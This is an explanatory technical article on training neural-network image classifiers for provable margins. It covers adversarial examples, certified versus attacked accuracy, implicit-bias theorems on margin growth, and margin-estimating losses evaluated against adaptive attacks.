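# Training neural networks for provable margins: robustness, speed of convergence and accuracy

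## What a margin is and what it takes to prove one

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Its margin at that photograph is, loosely, how much the picture can change before the output changes. Ordinary training rewards high scores for the right class on the training images, but it doesn't explicitly control the margin around those images, and nobody checks how large it is.

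Training for a margin is older than deep learning. The support vector machine, a linear classifier from the 1990s, picks the straight boundary between two classes that lies farthest from the nearest training point. That distance, the margin, has a simple formula for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, so much of the research on margins in deep learning is about how to work without one. Some methods estimate the margin and train on the estimate, while others compute a provable lower bound on it. The questions of whether such a network is harder to fool and whether it trains faster both need more careful wording than they usually get.

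### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave a practical reason to care about margins when they reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error most, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently evaded support vector machines and neural networks in a similar way, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Such altered inputs are usually called adversarial examples. They take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so testing a network on random noise reveals very little about them.

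Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a model's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker may change every value by up to ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per picture. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.03), the score can change by about 9.6.

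A norm measures how small a change is. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change, in the stated norm, that an attacker may make. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so radii are often written as multiples of 1/255. Common radii on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, and 36/255 (about 0.14) in ℓ2.

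These figures are not directly comparable, so "robust at 8/255" is meaningful only if the norm is known. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, some twelve times 36/255. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by less than one step of 1/255. But the ℓ2 attacker may also put the whole change into a single value and move it by 36 steps, while the ℓ∞ attacker can move each value by at most 8.

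The choice of norm also partly determines the method. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods based on provable bounds, covers only ℓ∞ because the algorithms it compares do. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which builds networks with limited sensitivity to their input, uses only ℓ2. Neither norm is a good model of what people notice in a picture.

### Three quantities that share a name

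The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Running the network once gives its exact value, which is negative when the network is wrong. Robustness depends on the input margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the two margins are very different despite the shared name.

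For a linear classifier with two classes, the input margin (the distance to the decision boundary) equals the output margin divided by a norm of the weights. That norm is the weights' ℓ2 length if the attacker's budget is in ℓ2, and the sum of their absolute values if it is in ℓ∞. Suppose the output margin of the first class is 3x₁ + 4x₂, which is 10 at the point (2, 1). It falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4), by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance, and 5 is the ℓ2 length of the weights. The boundary is therefore 10/5 = 2 units away. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower both coordinates by a full unit at once, which reduces the output margin by 3 + 4 = 7, so the boundary is 10/7, or about 1.43, units away. With more than two classes, the same calculation is done for each rival class, using the difference between the two classes' weights, and the input margin is the smallest result.

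Multiplying both weights by 100 raises the output margin to 1,000 without moving the boundary, so even in this example an output margin by itself is in arbitrary units.

The normalised margin removes this arbitrariness. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks for which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. Networks of ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero) have this property if they have no constant terms, with L equal to the number of layers. Doubling all the weights of such a network with three layers therefore multiplies its scores by eight. The normalised margin is the smallest output margin on the training data, divided by the size of the weights raised to the power L. For a linear classifier without a constant term, L is 1 and the normalised margin is the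 ℓ2 input margin of the closest training point. For a deeper network, the normalised margin is not a distance. It must be divided by the Lipschitz constant of the network with its weights rescaled to size 1 to give a lower limit on the input margin. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input.

The linear rule can fail for deep networks because the output margin falls at different rates in different places. For example, a single ReLU can produce an output margin of 10 − 200 · max(0, t − 0.02) along some direction, where t is the distance from the photograph. At the photograph, the output margin is 10 and its slope is zero, so the linear rule would put the boundary infinitely far away. But the ReLU switches on at a distance of 0.02, after which the output margin drops by 200 per unit and reaches zero at 0.07.

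Real networks behave similarly. Brau and colleagues plotted the output margin of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a widely used 56-layer image classifier, had an output margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other network was built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its output margin directly gives a radius within which its answer cannot change, here about 0.24. By the tutorial's formula, that radius corresponds to an output margin of only about 0.34. The second network's output margin was thus about a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its guaranteed radius was more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's margin reached zero. At a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change the ResNet's answer on this image but not the other network's.

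This is one image, so it illustrates the point but doesn't show how networks behave in general. If anything, the comparison understates the difference in margin between the two networks. The ResNet's 0.07 is the distance to a boundary point in one plane through the image, and a nearer boundary point may lie outside that plane. The 0.24 is a proved lower bound, so the true input margin is at least that large.

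### The worst case, from below and from above

If large scores do not give robustness, training has to aim at the neighbourhood of each input as well as the input itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, (x, y) is an input and its correct class, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and L is the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The attacker picks δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and training adjusts θ to make that maximum as small as possible (the outer minimum).

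Nobody can, in general, solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the allowed radius and takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the point back inside the radius after any step that leaves it. Training on the inputs that such an attack finds is called adversarial training. To test the attack, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though they acknowledged that it does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that such searches miss.

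The loss that an attack finds within the radius is a lower bound on the worst loss there. Adversarial training pushes down this lower bound, but the true worst loss may be higher. A certificate uses a proven upper bound on the worst loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP), for instance, computes such a bound by passing a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network, layer by layer. If the network's answer stays the same everywhere within these limits, no attack within the radius can change it, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Certified training uses these upper bounds, or a mixture of bounds and attacks, as its loss. The certified radius is the radius for which the proof succeeds, and it is never larger than the input margin.

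Neither a failed attack nor a failed certificate shows whether a network is robust. The attack may be weak, and the bound used for the certificate may be too loose, as Zhao points out.

Computing the worst case exactly is hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is to decide whether any input meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, such as "within 8/255 of this photograph in ℓ∞, and scored at least as high for cat as for dog". A proposed answer is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any 3-SAT puzzle, a logic puzzle in which at least one of the three statements in every clause must be true. If each q is 1 when its statement is true and 0 when it is false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 when the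 clause is satisfied and 0 when it isn't, and it needs only one ReLU. A network that adds up these expressions can output the number of clauses exactly when some assignment solves the puzzle. (A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for all 3-SAT puzzles, and no such solver is known.

A certificate requires solving the opposite problem, deciding whether *every* input in the region is safe. This problem is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty. Given a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, even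 when the networks have one hidden layer and the noise has a fixed size.

None of this means that the networks people actually train are hard to verify, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that it does. A brute-force check of n ReLUs may have to cover 2ⁿ cases, since each ReLU can be on or off, yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Certified training is partly meant to produce networks for which the proof is feasible.

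### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Three percentages summarise how a network does on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack of radius ε. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a certificate holds at radius ε. The share that no attack of that radius could break lies somewhere between the certified and the attacked figure. (Names vary: Mao and colleagues write "natural" and "adversarial" accuracy for the clean and attacked kinds.)

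How wide the gap is depends heavily on the training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, Mao and colleagues report these figures for a network trained on PGD attacks and for one trained on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| PGD attacks and interval bounds | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

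The two networks have about the same accuracy under attack. The second network's true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, but achieving this meant losing 24 points of clean accuracy. The first network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 36%. Its certified accuracy of zero is a rough figure, based on the verifier certifying none of the first ten images with 1,000 seconds for each. The verifier could not determine whether the network was robust on those images, so the zero does not show that the network is easy to break.

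Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. When a network is in use, nobody supplies the correct class, so the certificate applies to whichever class the network scored highest. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, a large certified radius guarantees that it will make the same mistake on slightly altered pictures of that dog. A classifier that always answers "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every input, yet it is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it excludes stable mistakes, but measuring it requires test inputs with known labels.

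### What "faster" can mean

Claims that margin training is faster or slower mix up three measurements. The first is the number of training steps a network needs to fit its training data (classify all or nearly all of it correctly). The second is the number of steps it needs to reach a given margin. The third is computing time, in hours on stated hardware.

The first two can be very far apart. Lyu and Li trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the normalised margin kept growing long after the networks had fitted the data. With a constant step size, it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss shrank, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of passes. Counting only the steps needed to fit the data would miss this difference.

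Computing time depends on both the number of training steps and how long each one takes. Elsayed and colleagues trained networks with a loss that estimates the input margin, and found that training took roughly 20% to 60% longer on the same processor than with the usual cross-entropy loss. If each step took that much longer, a method would still save time if it halved the number of steps, but not if it cut them by only a tenth.

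## Whether ordinary training already produces a robust margin

Ordinary training increases a margin even though its loss has no margin term. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns a linear classifier into a support vector machine. Lyu and Li extended this result to deep networks, but their extension concerns the normalised margin rather than the input margin, so it does not remove the need for special training methods. Later theorems describe data on which ordinary training produces a network that is easy to fool.

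### What gradient descent converges to

Take a network with a single output f(θ; x), whose sign is the predicted class, and labels y of +1 or −1. The output margin of an example is then y · f(θ; x). Lyu and Li need three conditions. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that it has the scaling property behind the normalised margin, f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x). The loss must shrink exponentially as the output margin grows, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do. And training must at some point reach a loss so low that the network classifies every training example correctly. (A two-layer ReLU network may have constant terms in its first layer and still be homogeneous with L = 2, since doubling all its weights and constants multiplies its output by four.)

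Once the network fits the data, larger weights raise every output margin and lower the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction matters for the answers. With the loss e^(−q), an example with an output margin q of 5 contributes about 0.0067, while one with a margin of 10 contributes about 0.000045, about 150 times less. Nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest output margins, so training improves those. Lyu and Li made this precise with a smoothed margin, log(1/loss) divided by ‖θ‖^L, which approaches the normalised margin as the weights grow. They proved that the smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is low enough, provided that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

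They also showed which directions the weights can settle into, using this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Solving it is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. With L = 2, weights with a normalised margin of 0.01 need a size of 10 to give every example an output margin of at least 1, while weights with a normalised margin of 0.04 need a size of only 5. Gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of this problem. At a KKT point, there is a number λ_i for each example such that four conditions hold:

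- y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i. The network classifies every example correctly, with an output margin of at least 1.
- θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(θ; x_i), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The weights are a weighted sum of the directions that raise the examples' output margins fastest.
- λ_i ≥ 0 for every i. An example can pull the weights only towards a larger output margin for itself, never towards a smaller one.
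- λ_i = 0 unless y_i f(θ; x_i) = 1. Only the examples with the smallest output margin contribute, like the support vectors that give the support vector machine its name.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a case small enough to check by hand. The network is max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂), and the two training points are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The KKT point is w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, where both output margins are 1. In the order (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂), the gradients of these margins are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Half their sum equals the parameter vector, so the second condition holds with both λ equal to 0.5. Between the two points the network computes f(x) = x, so its boundary is at 0. This is one unit from each point, the largest distance any classifier can achieve from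 both. In this case the network with the largest normalised margin also has the largest input margin, although gradient descent approaches it extremely slowly.

Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point, but they did not prove that the weights settle on a single direction. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction converges for a broad class of deep homogeneous networks.

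The four KKT conditions guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear classifier, but for deeper networks they are only first-order conditions, and in some known cases a KKT point is not even a local optimum. However, this is the smaller problem for robustness.

### A larger normalised margin can mean a smaller input margin

The problem above minimises the size of the weights, and nothing in it refers to distances between inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show the consequence by comparing two networks on the same data. In 100 dimensions, their data set has 100 points, each with the value 10 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others. Half of the points have label +1 and half −1. Both networks have one ReLU per coordinate and add or subtract its output according to the label of the corresponding point:

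| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU for coordinate j | max(0, 0.2x_j − 1) | max(0, 0.1x_j) |
| Output margin on every training point | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 204 | 101 |
| Normalised margin | 1/204 | 1/101 |
| Input margin (ℓ2) | 5 | about 1.4 |

Network B has about twice the normalised margin of network A but less than a third of its input margin. In network A, the constant −1 keeps every ReLU except the point's own well below its threshold, so an attacker must move some coordinate by 5 to switch another one on. In network B, the other 99 ReLUs are exactly at their thresholds. Adding 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to the opposite class changes the input by only 0.4 × √50 ≈ 2.8 in ℓ2, but it moves the output from 1 to −1. Half of that change is enough to bring the output to zero. The constants that protect network A count as weights, so minimising the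 weights favours removing them.

The gap widens with the dimension d. The input margin of network A is √d/2, while the attack on network B needs a change of about 2.8 however large d is.

### Nearly orthogonal data

Network B is only an illustration, but the main theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network of any width. It assumes m training inputs of norm √d in d dimensions, with each class making up at least a fixed share of them. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, in the sense that m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs.

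Under these assumptions, one vector is enough to attack every training example:

z = η · Σ y_i x_i

The perturbation z is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, scaled by a small factor η. Subtracting z from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the network's answer. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m), so it stays bounded if p stays bounded and m grows in proportion to d. For about √d/log d random inputs, the length is roughly d^(1/4). In both cases, a much more robust network exists. With one ReLU per training example and suitable constants, flipping any of its answers takes a change of length more than √d/8, as long as no two inputs have an inner product above d/2 in absolute value.

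The proof uses the second KKT condition, which in a two-layer network makes each neuron's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs, with plus signs for examples of the class the neuron supports and minus signs for the others. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the weight vector of every neuron that supports the positive class points partly along Σ y_i x_i, and that of every neuron that supports the negative class points partly the opposite way. Subtracting z from a positive example therefore lowers or leaves unchanged the input to every positive neuron and raises the input to the negative ones. Some negative neurons may start below their thresholds, but the KKT conditions limit how far below. The first part of the change brings them up to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the output from 1 to −1 or less.

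The theorem holds for all widths and all KKT points, so a wider network or a different starting point would not help. Finding the global optimum of the margin problem would not help either, because it is also a KKT point. The attack depends only on the training data, so the same z works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could converge to on those data.

These assumptions are far from the conditions of ordinary image classification. Even if pictures of CIFAR-10's size (d = 3,072) were exactly orthogonal, m could be at most 1,024, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and they are nowhere near orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues relaxed the limit so that it applies only to the examples with the smallest output margin, but the number of such examples isn't known before training.

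Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. They trained two-layer networks on random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for d = 1,000). Moving the examples along a single direction, by a distance well below √d, still flipped all those near the smallest output margin. In the larger data sets, these were at least 92% of all examples. Widths from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. To get close to a KKT point, they kept raising the step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, which is much further than people normally train.

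### Clustered data and feature averaging

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the nearly orthogonal examples with nearly orthogonal clusters. This allows many more training examples than dimensions, as well as statements about test data. The data come from k clusters with centres of length √d, and each cluster belongs entirely to one of two classes. The noise around a centre can be as large as the centre, but k has to be small compared with d.

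With enough training examples to cover all k clusters, every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network classifies nearly all test inputs correctly. Another two-layer ReLU network is both accurate and robust, and flipping its answer on a typical test input takes an ℓ2 change of more than √d/8. But at every KKT point, a change of order √(d/k) flips the answer on nearly all test inputs, and again the same vector works for all of them. Up to constants, KKT points are less robust than the robust network by a factor of √k, which would be about ten for 100 clusters. With only a handful of clusters, the theorem gives no meaningful gap.

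A linear classifier shows where the factor comes from. Suppose its weight vector is 1/d times the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its class. The output margin at each centre is then about 1. The k centres are nearly orthogonal and have length √d, so the weight vector has length about √(kd)/d = √(k/d), and the decision boundary is about √(d/k) from each centre. An attacker can move the input a little towards every cluster of the other class and away from every cluster of its own class, and the effects on the output add up. In the robust network only one neuron is active near any given input, so only one cluster's direction affects the output. Frei and colleagues point out that if the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has a robust radius of order √d.

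These theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent after a finite number of steps and found the same weakness. They fixed the second layer, started from very small random weights and assumed exactly orthogonal cluster centres. Under these conditions, the weight vector of every positive neuron comes close to a multiple of the average of all the positive cluster centres, and the same holds for negative neurons and negative centres. The network therefore behaves much like the linear classifier above, and a perturbation of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify nearly all test inputs.

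If averaging is the cause, labels that distinguish the clusters should help, and Li and colleagues proved that they do in this setting. When the network learns to predict the cluster, and its answers are then combined into the original two classes, each neuron lines up with a single cluster centre and the classifier is robust to changes of order √d. They also constructed a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile, so robustness also depends on which network gradient descent finds.

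The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which would mean billions of dimensions even for ten clusters, but the neurons still averaged in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the ten classes grouped into two. Networks trained on all ten labels were more accurate on the two-class task under ℓ2 PGD attacks than networks trained on two labels. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't provide a remedy for ordinary CIFAR-10 training, which already uses ten labels. The ResNet-56 in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues was still fragile.

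### A different activation function

Min and Vidal kept the two labels and changed the neurons instead. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a polynomial ReLU, which replaces max(0, w·x) with

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector, so the neuron responds much less to inputs not closely aligned with that vector.

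The change affects which directions the neurons take early in training, while the weights are still small. Suppose a positive neuron has a cosine of 0.8 with one positive cluster centre and 0.4 with another. With the ordinary ReLU, both centres pull on it equally, and it drifts towards their average. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the squared cosine, 0.64 against 0.16, so the nearer centre pulls four times as hard and the neuron tends to align with that centre alone.

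Min and Vidal compared two hand-constructed classifiers on data with K orthogonal cluster centres of length 1 and little noise. The classifier that averages over clusters fails at a radius of about 1/√K, while the one with a polynomial neuron for each cluster withstands changes of up to almost √2/2, or about 0.71, for any K. In 2024 they conjectured, with support from simulations, that training reaches these classifiers. Min and Vidal (2025) proved this for p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (a GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is a set of clusters with bell-shaped noise). They also proved that no classifier can withstand a radius of √2/2 on these data while remaining accurate. The centres of two clusters are √2 apart, so any boundary between them is within half that distance of at least one cluster.

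The 2025 proof has narrow conditions. It uses squared error as the loss and covers a limited period of training, so it does not rely on the KKT theorem. The starting weights must be very small, and each neuron must start clearly closer to one cluster centre than to the others. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not meet this last condition. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still reached the robust classifier, unless the starting weights were large.

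The evidence on real images is encouraging but indirect. Min and Vidal (2024) trained two-layer networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. However, the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain.

### What separates the two sides

The positive and negative results concern almost the same data. The table puts them on a common scale, with k orthogonal or nearly orthogonal clusters whose centres have length √d. It omits constants that are not given in the proofs.

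| Result | Activation | Labels | Training covered | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | ReLU | Two classes | Endless, from any start that leads to a good fit | Fails at order √(d/k) |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU | Two classes | Finite, from small random weights | Fails at order √(d/k) |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU | One per cluster | Finite, from small random weights | Withstands order √d |
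| Min and Vidal, 2025 | Polynomial, p > 2 | Two classes | Finite, from small, well-placed weights | Withstands almost 0.71√d |

The results do not contradict each other, because each of the robust outcomes changes either the labels or the activation. The KKT theorem does not explain the difference, since polynomial ReLU networks are also homogeneous and, with a logistic loss, also converge to KKT points of a margin problem. The settings differ in which functions of the input a network can represent with small weights. Someone choosing a training method therefore cannot infer a large input margin from a growing normalised margin alone. They would also need to know how the data are structured and whether the architecture suits that structure, which is rarely possible for photographs.

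### Deeper networks and other optimisers

The KKT theorem holds for homogeneous networks of any depth, and later work has extended it. Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved it for every steepest-descent method, a family that includes ordinary gradient descent. The optimiser determines which norm of the weights appears in the margin problem. For sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and is closely related to Adam, the norm is the size of the largest weight instead of the ℓ2 length. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same kind of margin problem for Adam itself and for Muon, on networks without the sharp corner of a ReLU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to deep networks that are not homogeneous. All these margins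 are still measured relative to the size of the weights, so the extensions do not make the input margin any larger.

The proofs of fragility described here are for two-layer networks, and the evidence for deeper ones is experimental. Min and Vidal (2025) trained several networks on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks both fell well short of the best possible radius, while a two-layer network with p = 3 came close to it. Tanh, another common activation function, did not help, so replacing the ReLU is not enough by itself.

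Longer training can still improve robustness. In Lyu and Li's experiments, ℓ2 robustness rose noticeably on both training and test images as the normalised margin grew. This is compatible with the fragility theorems, which compare the final network with the most robust one possible, not with the same network earlier in training.

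## Losses that estimate the margin without proving it, and how attacks have tested them

If ordinary training does not reliably produce a large input margin, the loss can be changed to reward one. Computing the exact distance to the decision boundary is too slow, so several training methods reward an estimate of it. The estimate can grow because the boundary has moved away from the training points or because the estimate has become less accurate. The practical way to tell which has happened is to attack the trained network. Attacks have lowered the reported accuracy of most such methods, in one case to almost zero.

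### Extrapolating from the slope

Elsayed and colleagues start from the exact distance at which a rival class i ties with the correct class y:

d = min ‖δ‖ subject to f_i(x + δ) = f_y(x + δ)

Here f_i(x) is the score of class i. Write g(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x) for the score gap. Near x, the gap is roughly g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ, where ∇g is its gradient with respect to the input. Applying the rule for linear classifiers to this straight-line approximation, with the gradient in place of the weights, gives an estimated distance of g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖. The loss for each rival class is

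max(0, γ − g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖)

where γ is the distance that training aims for. Elsayed and colleagues take either the largest of these losses or their sum. They also apply the formula to hidden layers, with the layer's output in place of x.

Where the function curves, such an estimate can be far too large, as in the earlier ReLU example, and training can inflate it further. Suppose the input is a single number and the score gap is g(t) = 1 − t − 90t², with the training point at t = 0. The gap there is 1 and the slope is −1, so the estimated distance is 1. But the gap reaches zero at t = 0.1, a tenth of the estimate. If training changes the function to 1 − 0.5t − 95t², the estimate doubles to 2 and the loss falls, but the boundary stays at 0.1.

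A shortcut in the implementation weakens this incentive. Differentiating the denominator requires second derivatives and much more memory, so Elsayed and colleagues treat it as a constant when they compute each weight update. Training then does not directly reward flattening the slope. The update also doesn't account for larger weights making the slope steeper, so part of it may go into raising all the scores without moving any boundary.

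The target distance γ did little to limit training. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues set γ to at least 5,000, while the average estimated distance at the input was about 100. The hinge term therefore almost never reached zero, and training kept increasing the estimate.

They tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, with an iterative version of it, and with attacks computed on other networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 was 44% with the margin loss and 33% with cross-entropy. This is weak evidence, because FGSM and the margin estimate both rely on the slope at x, so a misleading slope makes both unreliable. The iterative version recomputes the slope as it moves, but it has no random restarts. Neither of the two large re-evaluations from 2020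 described below lists this loss among its main results, so it remains unclear how well networks trained with it resist stronger attacks.

### Searching for the boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that such local estimates are often inaccurate, and they search for the boundary instead. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ J(x)

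The first sum covers the correctly classified examples and the second covers the misclassified ones. J is an ordinary classification loss, β sets the balance between the two sums, and d(x) is the input margin. The cap d_max stops training from pushing examples that are already far from the boundary even farther away.

Ding and colleagues prove that changing the weights to lower the loss at the nearest boundary point increases d(x), given a suitable step size and some technical conditions. In the one-dimensional example, the slope at the boundary is −19, so raising the score gap there by 0.1 should move the boundary by about 0.1/19, or 0.005. The boundary does move from 0.1 to about 0.105. The slope formula's estimate would instead rise from 1 to 1.1.

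In practice, the training approximates the nearest boundary point. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD at the distance it last recorded for that image, then moves backward or forward along the direction PGD found until a smoothed version of the output margin reaches zero. If the resulting distance is below d_max, the network trains on that point. The smoothing tends to make the distance slightly too short, and PGD may make it too long by missing a nearer boundary in another direction, so the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true distance.

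The individual distances address a weakness of adversarial training with a fixed radius. If ε is larger than an example's margin, lowering the worst loss within ε may not move the boundary away from the example. Ding and colleagues measured the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training at a fixed radius, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. In ℓ∞, adversarial training at 24/255 reached an accuracy of only about 10%, which is chance level. MMA training with a cap of 32/255 reached 84.36% accuracy on clean images and 47.18% under attack at 8/255.

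When the network was trained on the margin objective alone, its loss became very flat around the images and PGD had more difficulty finding the boundary, which was a sign of trouble. Ding and colleagues therefore gave one third of the total weight to the loss on unaltered images, which made the loss steeper again. Their evaluation, thorough for its time, combined PGD from ten random starts with attacks computed on 31 other networks, for a total of 320 attacks per image. They also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images, and it found nothing that PGD had missed.

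### Weighting examples by their apparent margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, keep the fixed radius but vary how much each image counts. They observed that even large networks cannot fit all the attacked training images, and concluded that training should concentrate on images near the boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, measures nearness by the number of PGD steps κ, out of K, for which the network still classifies the image correctly. The weight is

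w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

In the main experiments, λ was 0 and K was 10. An image that the network misclassifies before the attack begins gets a weight of almost 1, one that stays correctly classified for five steps gets 0.5, and one that stays correctly classified for all ten gets about 0.00005. Training then rescales the weights within each batch. An image on which this attack fails therefore has almost no influence, even if a better attack would succeed on it.

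On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞, just under 8/255, GAIRAT had 53.76% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at the end of training, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. With five random starts of 40 steps each, the accuracies were 50.32% and 46.08%. Both methods scored higher when the best checkpoint from each run was used instead of the last. But Zhang and colleagues reported in an appendix that an attack with a different loss reduced the accuracy of both methods to around 40% on a smaller network. They attributed this to a mismatch between the attack used in training and the one used in testing.

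### How an attack adapts to a defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. A standard attack with access to the weights does not meet this definition. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their inventors, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the inventors' own. They concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

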